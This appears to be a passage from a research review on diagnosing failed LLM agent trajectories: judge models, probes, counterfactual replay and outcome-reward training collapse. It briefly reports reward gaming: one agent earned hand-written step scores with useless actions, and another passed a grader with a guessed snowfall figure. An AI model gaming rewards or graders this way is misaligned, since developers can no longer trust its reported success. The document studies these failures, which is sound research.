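With only the checklist, the judge almost never recognised a wrong plan. Barke and colleagues explain that it used "departure from instructions" as a catch-all, so a developer who relied on it would have tried to make the agent follow its plan more closely when the plan itself was wrong. Giving the judge the broken rules as well largely fixed this, but that result is based on six failures and covers only whether the judge named the right cause. The study doesn't report step accuracy for each category, so we can't say whether plan errors are harder to locate than tool errors. We can't compare invalid calls either, because none of the critical failures in τ-bench were invalid calls.

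Broken rules can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One log, the coordinating agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that. A safety filter blocked the system much later, at step 51. The evidence led the judge to the block, which was real but not where the attempt had gone wrong.

### Searching logs too long to read

The methods so far assume that the judge can read most of the log. Raj and colleagues argue that when a log is very long, the judge tends to settle on the first plausible explanation and leave the rest of the log unread. Their judge opens parts of the log with tools and gives a first diagnosis. In each of three further turns, they prompt it to challenge that diagnosis and look at evidence it hasn't examined. They call this Continual Search. As a control, they start from the same first diagnosis and only ask the judge to reconsider it.

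Each collection below has its own scoring rule, so scores can be compared only within a row. The first four rows use F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the labelled causes and reports few wrong ones.

| Collection and median length | Judge | First diagnosis | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
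| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL, 100,000 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL, 100,000 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| Who&When short logs, 2,400 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who&When short logs, 2,400 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

Opus 4.8 improved only when the prompt told it to look for new evidence. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 improved as much when asked to think again as when told to search. On the short logs, further turns made the results worse. The judge had already read nearly everything, and asking it for another answer sometimes made it give up a correct one.

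On TRAIL, a majority vote among four independent diagnoses by Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, worse than a single diagnosis. The vote cost $6.52 per log, compared with $3.43 for Continual Search.

An extra turn was especially useful for failures that were not the agent's fault. Some MegaRCA-Mix failures were caused by the benchmark itself, for example by a faulty grader. Opus 4.8 identified 5% of these in its first diagnosis and 50% after one more turn, with no false alarms. A specialised auditing tool found 83%, but about half of its reports were false alarms.

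In the largest third of the MegaRCA-Mix logs, where searching should matter most, the final diagnoses were no better than the first ones.

### Learning from failures that nobody has labelled

To avoid labelling steps, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP, which learns what steps in failed trajectories normally look like and then searches for the one that differs. It uses the internal numbers that a model computes when it reads text, rather than asking the model questions.

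For each step, an open model with 8 or 9 billion parameters reads the log up to that point, and SOAP averages the model's internal numbers over the step's text. This gives one long list of numbers, v, for each step. SOAP then finds the main directions along which these lists extend in a collection of failed logs, and selects a range of them. Since most steps even in a failed attempt are ordinary, these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. A step that has little in common with them gets a high error score:

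S = 1 / (q + ε)

Here q is the average squared projection of v onto the selected directions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The step with the highest score is often a consequence of the error. In one log, an agent wrote code that looped over the results of a web search that had returned nothing, and the program crashed. The crash report scored higher than the faulty code. SOAP corrects for this by passing some of the score back to earlier steps:

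S′ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of the steps after step i. A later step gets more weight if the model's attention from that step to step i is higher. The parameter γ sets the strength of the correction. In this log, the correction moved the blame from the crash report to the code.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of short Who&When logs and 34.5% of long ones. ErrorProbe scored 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model, and 49.2% and 16.1% with GPT-5. SOAP takes less than a second per log. The test sets are again small, with 63 short logs and 29 long ones in each of three random splits.

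SOAP does use labels for a fifth of the logs to choose its settings, including the range of directions and the value of γ. The choice of settings affects its accuracy. When the team replaced the directions learned from failed logs with random ones and chose the other settings again, SOAP still found the step in 33.3% of short logs and 25.3% of long ones, compared with 12.1% and 5.1% by chance. More than half of its advantage over chance therefore doesn't depend on what it learned from failures. Some of the rest may come from simple features of the steps, since picking the longest step is right about 19% of the time on both sets.

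### Whether small models know more than they say

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judge models that give wrong answers still contain the right one internally. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers at one point, multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results. The team trained the probes on labelled logs, without changing the model itself, to give the decisive step a high total and all other steps a low one. On a new log, the probe's answer is the step with the highest total.

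Zheng and colleagues tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In short logs, the probes found the labelled step 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, while each model's best result from three prompting methods was between 11% and 24%. In long logs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for prompting. The probe did better than prompting for every model in both short and long logs, a difference they call a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

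If the information is there, it should be possible to get it into the answer. The team tried to do this with grafting, an intervention on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on.

1. Find the "locator" heads, whose attention falls most heavily on the labelled step in the training logs when the model is about to answer.
2. Find the "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model actually gives.
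3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote for a step and add a signal for its number to the output of the writer heads.

Grafting beat the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets, though by varying amounts. Qwen 7B's score rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on short logs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones, a difference of one log.

The probes could have picked up regularities in the labels, so these results do not establish that the models represent the cause of a failure. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labels from the same dataset. In the short logs, the decisive step is on average about the fourth. In the long logs, the web browser is the agent most often labeled as responsible. A model's internal numbers contain information about both position and speaker, so a probe could use either to predict the label. Zheng and colleagues do not report results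 for a probe given only these two features, or for one trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the probes' performance such regularities explain.

Such a probe would also miss later events, because the models read from left to right and their activations at step 5 can't reflect anything from step 6 onwards. Whether an error is decisive depends partly on whether the agent recovers from it, so the probe could detect at most that a step looks wrong, or looks like the steps that annotators tend to blame. The locator heads don't have this limitation, because they act after the model has read the whole log, but a head that simply favours early steps could also qualify as a locator.

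The probes' accuracy is probably real. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained a similar probe on Qwen3.5-9B, choosing the layer without using the test logs, and it reached 43.9% on short logs and 20.7% on long ones. A better test of what the probe detects would be to correct the labelled error, leave the rest of the log unchanged, and see whether the step's score falls.

For larger models, the gap may be small or absent. The direct answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 5 were slightly more accurate on short logs than the best of the seven probes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't improve answers. This held among the small models, but when asked directly, all five large commercial models did far better than any small model.

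### Weak models, missing information or disputed labels

The low accuracy in 2025 was partly due to weak models. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran binary search with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 41.8% on short logs and from 4.6% to 21.8% on long ones.

Missing information also contributes to judges' errors. Telling the GPT-5 judge the correct answer to the task raised those figures by 5.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues report that judges do substantially better on the TraceElephant benchmark when they see the complete record of an execution. A successful attempt at the same task can also help. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to narrow the search to the places where the failed attempt took a different course, then reruns the task to check each of them. AgenTracer, a model trained to identify the decisive step, also gets some of its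 training labels from replays.

In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing information by removing images from the logs of 270 failed attempts at operating computers and controlling robots. In 145 of these logs, nobody could verify the diagnosis without the images. Removing all images lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score for classifying the error by 6.7 points out of 100 in those 145 logs and raised it by 0.4 in the rest. Even with every image available, Sol scored only 39.3 for locating the error, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, and 35.6 for classifying it.

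Sol's explanations were much more convincing than its diagnoses. It scored 75.7 for backing up its claims with evidence from the log. Its accounts of how the error spread scored 84.9 for support from the log, but only 15.0 for naming the same events as the human annotators and 2.9 for connecting them in the same way. Sol helped grade that support, which may have favoured it. A well-supported explanation is therefore not a reliable sign that the judge has found the right step.

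The labels are harder to assess. *DeFA* includes results on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose creators inserted the errors and so know where they are. An all-at-once judge using GLM-5.2 found the error in 69.7% of those logs, compared with 17.9% in Who&When. Log length can't explain the difference. Logs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, and even if all of the judge's correct answers in Who&When had been on short logs, its accuracy on those short logs would have been only 26%. The labels in Who&When may be less reliable, or inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones. Scoring is also more lenient in Who&When Pro, where some logs have several accepted answers.

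In 29% of the Who&When logs, the same judge was off by exactly one step, more than one would expect from guessing. Perhaps it chose an instruction where the annotator had chosen the step that carried it out, or the reverse. Such a miss would hardly hinder a developer, but it counts the same as a miss of fifty steps.

Disputed labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The annotators of Who&When marked at most 30% of their labels as uncertain, so a judge that missed all of those and got everything else right would still score at least 70%, twice what Opus 5 achieved on long logs. The labels could account for most of the gap only if many of those the annotators felt sure about are also debatable.

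## Replaying a failed trajectory with one step changed

A developer can test a diagnosis without a label by correcting the step that supposedly caused the failure and letting the agent continue.

### The procedure and its control

1. Choose a suspected step and write a replacement for it.
2. Restore the conversation, files and databases to their state just before that step.
3. Carry out the replacement and show the agent the result.
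4. Let the agent continue by itself to the end, and grade the outcome.
5. Repeat 2 to 4 several times, because the agent's choices vary from run to run.
6. Do all this again with the agent's original action instead of the replacement.

The reruns with the original action are the control group. Without them, a useless correction can look effective. Suppose a developer blames the failure of trajectory C on its opening line, which only acknowledges the request, and rewords it. The agent then chooses its formula and the order of its calls again, and succeeds 25% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in three reruns is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Even if two successes out of three were required, the correction would pass 16% of the time. But reruns with the original opening line also succeed 25% of the time, so the rewording achieved nothing. If the developer instead makes the agent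 load the account before reading the rate, it succeeds every time, while control reruns with the original action at that step never succeed.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this difference in success rates to score diagnoses. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the software can repeat every recorded action and check that each result matches the original before it changes anything. Thirteen models each read 62 failed trajectories and proposed one replacement action per failure. The agent then continued five times after the replacement and five times after its original action.

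Replays from randomly chosen steps, with nothing corrected, succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the team had kept only failures that rarely went away by themselves. Replays from the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. The chance of success without a correction therefore depends heavily on where the replay starts, and the control has to start from the same step as the corrected replay.

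In one of these tasks, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the right refunds but failed because its email to the customer was missing something. The table shows four of the proposed corrections.

| Correction | Success after correction | Success after original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a complete email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
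| Step 34: look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The last correction replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average at +51.3 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest at +32.3, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Individual diagnoses are even less certain. If the true success rate is 25% both with and without the correction, the difference between two sets of five runs still has a standard deviation of 27 points.

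In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures on web tasks from three multi-agent systems and let each system start again from the beginning up to three times. Restarting fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer first fixed only 4.3%, and adding a critic fixed 3.7%.

The team's method uses rules and an LLM judge to find a suspicious step, then replays the run from there with an instruction suited to the type of fault. A single attempt fixed 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for a replay from a random step. Both kinds of replay gave the agent a second chance, so that doesn't explain the difference. But they differed in both the step and the instruction, and we don't know how much each contributed.

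Some reruns succeeded without fixing the original error. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. No attempt found the weather records, but one rerun guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

### Testing hypotheses with DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test an LLM's explanations of a failure. It splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan may have failed for its own reason. For each part, an LLM names the step it suspects and writes a change, either a new plan or a different instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The agents then continue from that point three times with the change in place.

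| Tasks | Changes tested | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus, mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer counts a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts a hypothesis as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns but got hardly any closer to the answer, and as partly confirmed if they got noticeably closer. Overall, it confirmed 49 of 234 hypotheses and refuted 46. The success rates are shares of reruns. They cannot be read as the share of tasks repaired, because DoVer tested several changes on most of the failed GAIA and AssistantBench tasks.

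One refuted hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again made no difference. More than half of the hypotheses remained inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the change. In one case, the web browser was supposed to jump to the end of an article but could only scroll one page at a time. After the team added a tool for this and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

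The labels "confirmed" and "refuted" are both stronger than the evidence supports. The main results include no reruns with the original plan or instruction, so some hypotheses may have been confirmed only because a rerun succeeded by chance. A refuted hypothesis may also be right. For example, if an agent always reads the rate too early, correcting the formula in trajectory D will never produce a success, even though the formula was wrong.

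*AgentDebug* looks for the root-cause error, gives the agent feedback on it and lets it try again from there. This raised task success by up to 26%, though that is the best result rather than the average. Luan and colleagues' results for reflection and critics show why feedback needs to be compared with an equal number of plain retries.

### Producing training labels by replay

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses replay to produce labelled failures from the trajectories of six multi-agent frameworks. In failed trajectories, it corrects steps and labels the earliest one whose correction leads to success. In successful trajectories, it inserts a fault and labels the altered step if the attempt then fails. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures for training a model with 8 billion parameters.

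Chance can affect both kinds of label. If one successful replay is enough to label a step, searching for the earliest correction favours early steps. Suppose four harmless steps precede the real mistake and a replay from each has a 25% chance of succeeding. The probability of labelling a harmless step is then 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. After an inserted fault, the agent may fail for some other reason if it regenerates its later steps. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful attempts three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

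Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested the acceptance rules of DoVer, AgenTracer and a similar method in two simulated environments. The rules accept a correction after one success or two out of three, without ranking the accepted corrections. Corrections chosen this way had success rates 23 to 58 percentage points lower than those chosen by ranking all candidates on more reruns.

### Repairing a plan and repairing a tool call

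A corrected plan only helps if the agent carries it out, so replay tests the rest of the run as well as the plan. Trajectory B's only mistake was to use simple interest. If a developer substitutes the compound formula, the rerun succeeds only when the agent also loads the account before reading the rate, which it does 50% of the time. Correcting the order of calls in trajectory C works in every rerun, because the agent has already chosen the right formula. Both corrections remove the only mistake in the trajectory, but the plan error looks half as important as the call-order error.

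Ma and colleagues tested both new plans and new instructions, but their main results don't separate the two. Canale and Soulis could not test new plans because they replaced each step with a single tool call and removed any text that might pass advice to the agent. Their closest comparison is between 419 corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped and 373 that redid the faulty operation. The first kind resembles a new plan in that the agent still has to act on what it reads. It raised the success rate by 41.1 points on average, compared with 46.5 for redoing the operation. However, the failures in the two groups differ, so the gap may have nothing to do with the type of correction.

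A better experiment would correct only the plan in some reruns, and both correct the plan and prescribe the tool calls in others. The difference in performance between the two sets of reruns would show how much the agent loses in carrying out a good plan.

The results of a replay also depend on which model continues from the changed step. In a failed ALFWorld household task described by Liao and Liang, the most helpful correction for the original agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, was to go to the fridge at the first step. The larger Qwen2.5-14B didn't need help at that step, so the same correction helped it most at step 20. Across 30 such failures, the two models agreed on the best place for a correction 32% of the time, while two separate sets of reruns by the 7B model agreed 62% of the time.

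This matters when a developer uses a stronger model to test corrections for a weaker agent. In another 60 ALFWorld failures, the 7B agent's success rate was about 25 percentage points lower with corrections chosen using the 14B model's reruns than with corrections chosen using its own. Twenty reruns with the larger model were no more useful for choosing corrections than one or two with the agent itself.

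### Errors that cause other errors

Changing one step cannot repair every failure. The back-office tasks included five failures that none of the 13 models repaired. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, as in trajectory D. In other failures, one mistake leads to the next, so correcting the first may prevent the rest.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for such dependencies among the errors labelled in TRAIL and MAST. Their method first looks for pairs of error types in which A usually comes before B and B is more common in logs that contain A:

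P(B | A) − P(B | no A) > 0

This could be a coincidence, so the method tests some of the links. An LLM rewrites the step containing error A, and the agent's reasoning continues from there. One LLM judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs. The link passes the test if removing A makes B sufficiently less common. In TRAIL, for example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context.

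These tests keep every tool result unchanged, so they can miss an error's effect on later results. In trajectory C, the agent would still receive the 4% rate even if it loaded the right account first, so the test would miss the main consequence of the order error. The tests also do not measure whether the agent completes its task. Hou and colleagues leave an actual repair loop to future work.

To use the links between error types, an LLM judge first lists the errors it sees, then checks for others that often follow from them. On the GAIA part of TRAIL, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score for naming error types from 18.7 to 28.3 out of 100, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37.1 to 30.3. When GPT-4o also had to find the right step, it scored only 2.5% without the links and 2.0% with them. The main test used the same logs to build and evaluate the links. When the team kept some logs separate, F1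 still improved by 2 to 12 points in all four comparisons. The judges also received links based only on correlation, so these gains don't establish that one type of error causes another.

### Where replay fails

Many environments cannot be restored to an earlier state. Luan and colleagues instead gave the agents the recorded results of all calls before the chosen step and ran later calls live. In one replay, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded failed with a rate-limit error. Even with the earlier steps reproduced exactly, the original failure recurred in only 81% of replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. Ordinary logs may not contain enough information for a replay. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for the Who&When tasks because the published logs contained the agents' messages but not the state needed to resume.

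Some actions cannot be undone, which rules out repeated reruns. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. A developer can still replay such tasks in a simulation, as Canale and Soulis did, if the simulated tools behave like the real ones.

A correction can also give away the answer. If a developer changes any step of trajectory B to "the balance is 11,576.25", the agent will probably succeed, so every step will look decisive. Liao and Liang say *AgenTracer* runs this risk because the model that writes its corrections sees the correct answer. Canale and Soulis didn't tell their models why the agent failed and allowed them only one action. Even so, the best correction in the late-delivery task was to write the finished email, which did the agent's remaining work for it.

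The computation required rises quickly with the number of steps tested. Failures in the back-office tasks averaged 66 steps. For a failure of that length, testing one correction at every step, with five reruns and five controls each, would take 660 partial runs, or about as much computation as 330 complete ones. Testing only a few likely corrections takes much less. In the 60 ALFWorld failures, choosing a correction based on three reruns per candidate was only 2 points worse than using five.

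Better agents may also produce fewer failures to diagnose. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent that passed 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, it failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and when they replayed those failures without any correction, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A developer looking for the decisive error in such a run might be trying to explain a failure that happened by chance.

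### Whether replay confirms the labels

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 GAIA failures in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain. Nine of the uncertain logs contained several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Uncertain labels therefore seem to explain much of the judges' low scores, though GPT-5 still missed the labelled step in nearly half of the clear cases. The reviewers reread the logs but did not test the labels by replay.

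*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies a stricter check to 596 failures on τ-bench. After each change the agent made to the database, the researchers checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, and the label marks that stopping point by convention.

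Many labels therefore fall at or near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the log, matched 67% to 96% of the labels in their tests, but it did little better than chance on the failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm. They checked whether success was still possible, not whether this agent would have achieved it, so a correction might have helped in many of the other 530 failures too.

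In the back-office tasks, replay partly supported the models' consensus on which step was at fault. Corrections at the step most often chosen by the other models raised the success rate by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere. But GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth at repairing failures, though it would have ranked first if models were scored on how often they chose that step. The most direct test of the human annotators' labels would be to correct the steps they blamed and compare the results with a control, but none of these studies did this.

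Replaying a failed run with one step changed cannot always identify where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could save the run, and so could correcting the amount. Both corrections would pass the replay test, although only the first addresses why the refund was wrong.

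## Training with one reward for the whole trajectory

An agent can often learn without anyone knowing which of its steps went wrong. The simplest approach gives every step the same reward, based on the trajectory's outcome, and relies on helpful steps appearing more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones.

### The case for outcome rewards

The main argument for using one reward is that errors in credit, such as trajectory B's penalty for loading the right account, average out over many attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes outcome rewards as unbiased. But a judge that scores a certain kind of step wrongly will keep doing so however many trajectories the agent produces.

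Outcome rewards also need no step labels. A well-known comparison on mathematics problems used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026). A reward model trained on these judgements significantly outperformed one trained only on final answers. But Fan and colleagues note that models trained on step labels transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks, so an agent developer might have to collect new labels.

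A check of the final result is also harder to game than a reward for each step. When Fan and colleagues scored steps with a hand-written rule, the agent learned to earn those scores with actions that did nothing for the task. Outcome checks can be gamed too, as with the agent that guessed how often it had snowed in Chicago and passed.

The best-known success at a large laboratory is DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, as Zhang recounts. But it wrote a single answer to each problem, so we can learn less from it about agents.

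Small agents have also learned a lot from outcome rewards. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters in runs of 19,200 attempts each. Its success rate rose from 7.6% to 66.3% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 4.4% to 59.1% on WebShop. In earlier work, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model not trained on these tasks, scored 60.3% on ALFWorld and 35.9% on WebShop.

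*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that outcome rewards can also teach a model to benefit from a tool. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with and without a tool that runs code.

| Model and training | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 20.96% | 5.51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on outcomes | 28.33% | 28.63% |
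| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.56% | 20.17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on outcomes | 36.37% | 39.90% |

Before training, the tool made both models much worse. Afterwards, it helped the larger model and made almost no difference to the smaller one.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts at a task if they all fail. If an agent succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. At the untrained model's success rates, this is 53% for ALFWorld and 70% for WebShop. The actual shares of all-failure groups in Fan and colleagues' first iteration were 56% and 88%. WebShop's share may be higher than calculated partly because some of its tasks are much harder than others, which concentrates the successes in a few groups.

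The agent could still learn to write valid actions from the groups without a success, because the training program subtracted 0.1 for an output that was not a valid action. It could learn which actions would complete the task only from the few groups with a success.

The same problem returns when the agent becomes good at a task. At a 95% success rate, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts succeed and receive equal rewards, which again leaves no difference between them to learn from.

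One remedy is to make more attempts at each task. At WebShop's initial success rate, going from eight attempts to 64 lowers the chance that they all fail from 70% to 6%, but takes eight times as much compute. This becomes impractical for long tasks. In a simulation in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

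Another remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal and try other tasks. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) used this method in *Diversity Over Frequency* to train an agent that answers questions about images. They ended a training run once a single update required more than ten rounds of resampling, because training had become too slow.

If the agent has no chance of success from any situation it reaches, even a perfect value function gives every step an advantage of zero, so dividing the outcome among the steps more accurately would not help. The agent needs easier tasks, different attempts or information beyond the outcome, such as a judgement that opening the fridge was progress.

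### The echo trap

Agents trained on outcomes sometimes improve and then collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied this in four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice and may slide off course
- WebShop

Early in training on Bandit, the model's reasoning varied as it considered what the options' names implied and which option would give a higher reward. Later it repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. They suggest that training reinforces whatever wording happened to accompany a reward, and the model then learns from its own increasingly similar attempts.

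The spread of rewards within a group often dropped before the average reward collapsed. When the team trained with PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. After spikes in the size of the updates, the model usually did not recover.

Zhang describes agents that repeat the same tool call, and attributes this echo trap to credit based on the outcome, which is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments in *RAGEN* don't support such a specific explanation. The Bandit task has only one step, so the outcome cannot credit the wrong step, yet the model still collapsed. It also collapsed under PPO, whose value function doesn't give every step the same credit.

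Better credit assignment may still help. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, perhaps because the slippery ice makes a state's value hard to estimate. Neither method collapsed on WebShop.

Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented training collapse without changing how credit is assigned to each step of a trajectory. They ranked tasks by how much the rewards varied between attempts and trained only on the tasks with the most variation. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the attempts delayed the collapse from training step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it during the experiment. The method helped less with GRPO.

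The models also wrote less reasoning as training went on, with the average falling from 307 to 90 tokens per response in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 in Bandit. Poor credit assignment is a plausible cause, because some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning or false statements about the puzzle. Shorter reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance. In Sokoban, a model trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one that reasoned. But reasoning also got shorter in Bandit, where it did help (100% with reasoning, 81% without).

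### Reasoning that ignores the task

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse that is harder to notice, which they call template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it hardly depends on the task. To detect this, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write a given piece of reasoning for each task in the batch. If the reasoning is about as likely for the other tasks as for the actual one, it is probably a template.

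Their explanation is that a training update has two parts. One comes from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. The other keeps the model close to its original version and its outputs varied, and is about equally strong for every task. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the first part nearly disappears, so the second dominates and pushes the model towards generic reasoning that would suit any task.

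To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban puzzles by the variance of their rewards and trained four models, each on a different quarter. From the highest variance to the lowest, the models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of puzzles. They present this as direct causal evidence, but puzzles with varied rewards also tend to be of medium difficulty, which could make them better for learning. The results also fall less steadily than the paper states, since the fourth model did slightly better than the third.

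In another Sokoban experiment, the team compared two ways of increasing the variety of rewards. A higher score in the last column means the reasoning depended more on the task.

| Training data | Puzzles solved | Dependence on the task |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Only puzzles with varied rewards | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| All puzzles, but only the 8 best and 8 worst attempts at each | 16.8% | 0.20 |

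Both filters improved success without changing how credit is divided among steps, so low reward variety is a separate problem. The link to template collapse is weaker, because the second filter raised success while making the reasoning much less dependent on the puzzle. But filtering lowered GRPO's success on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. In a similar FrozenLake set-up, reward variance differed little between tasks, so the filter had little basis for choosing among them.

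### Penalties for good tool calls

An outcome reward penalises correct tool calls in failed attempts and rewards mistakes in successful ones. The second case could be common. In CostBench, GPT-4o usually reached the right answer even when it made premature calls, so an outcome reward would have rewarded most of those attempts.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines the first case. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with code, its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without the tool. It still called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

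The paper traces this to the total credit that tool calls receive. The version of GRPO it studies counts a trajectory's reward once for every turn when it calculates the average. Suppose three attempts succeed in two turns each and one fails in six. Half of the 12 turns then belong to successes, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the successful attempts write 20 tokens of tool calls per turn and the failed one writes 30, the total credit for those tokens is

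3 × 2 × 20 × (+1) + 6 × 30 × (−1) = −60

The total is negative even though three of the four attempts succeeded. In general, it is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Retries add to the imbalance because an agent whose code crashes usually tries again, and if the attempt still fails, every retry gets the penalty too, even one that ran correctly.

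Long attempts also have more influence on the update because every token has equal weight. In 73.6% of training batches, the total credit for tool calls was negative with this weighting but would have been positive if every attempt had counted equally.

However, a negative total does not prove that training discourages tool calls. Suppose an agent's code has crashed and the attempt will fail whether the agent retries or gives up. Both choices get the same penalty, and over many attempts the penalties cancel out. Giving every token equal weight is not a mistake either, since standard policy-gradient training also adds up all the tokens of a trajectory. The imbalance matters if the penalties fail to cancel in the limited number of attempts that training uses.

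The paper's proposed remedy, TACA, provides better evidence. It makes three changes:

1. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a task is negative, raise them all equally until the average is zero.
2. Compare the average rewards of attempts with and without tools, and use the difference to encourage or discourage the decision to call a tool.
3. Train the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier successful attempts.

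With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TACA raised average accuracy from 28.63% to 33.24%. Accuracy fell to 30.27% without the first change, 30.58% without the second and 30.21% without the third. Correcting the credit seems to help. But the third change, which adds practice without changing the advantages, contributed about as much, so part of the problem may be that the model loses its ability to write good calls.

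### Broken tool calls

Some agents stop making usable tool calls for a different reason. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained small models on tasks that required several calls. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance suddenly fell to almost zero. Special markers that should open a tool call or end a message began to appear in ordinary text. Eventually, most outputs were little more than an opening marker followed by an end marker.

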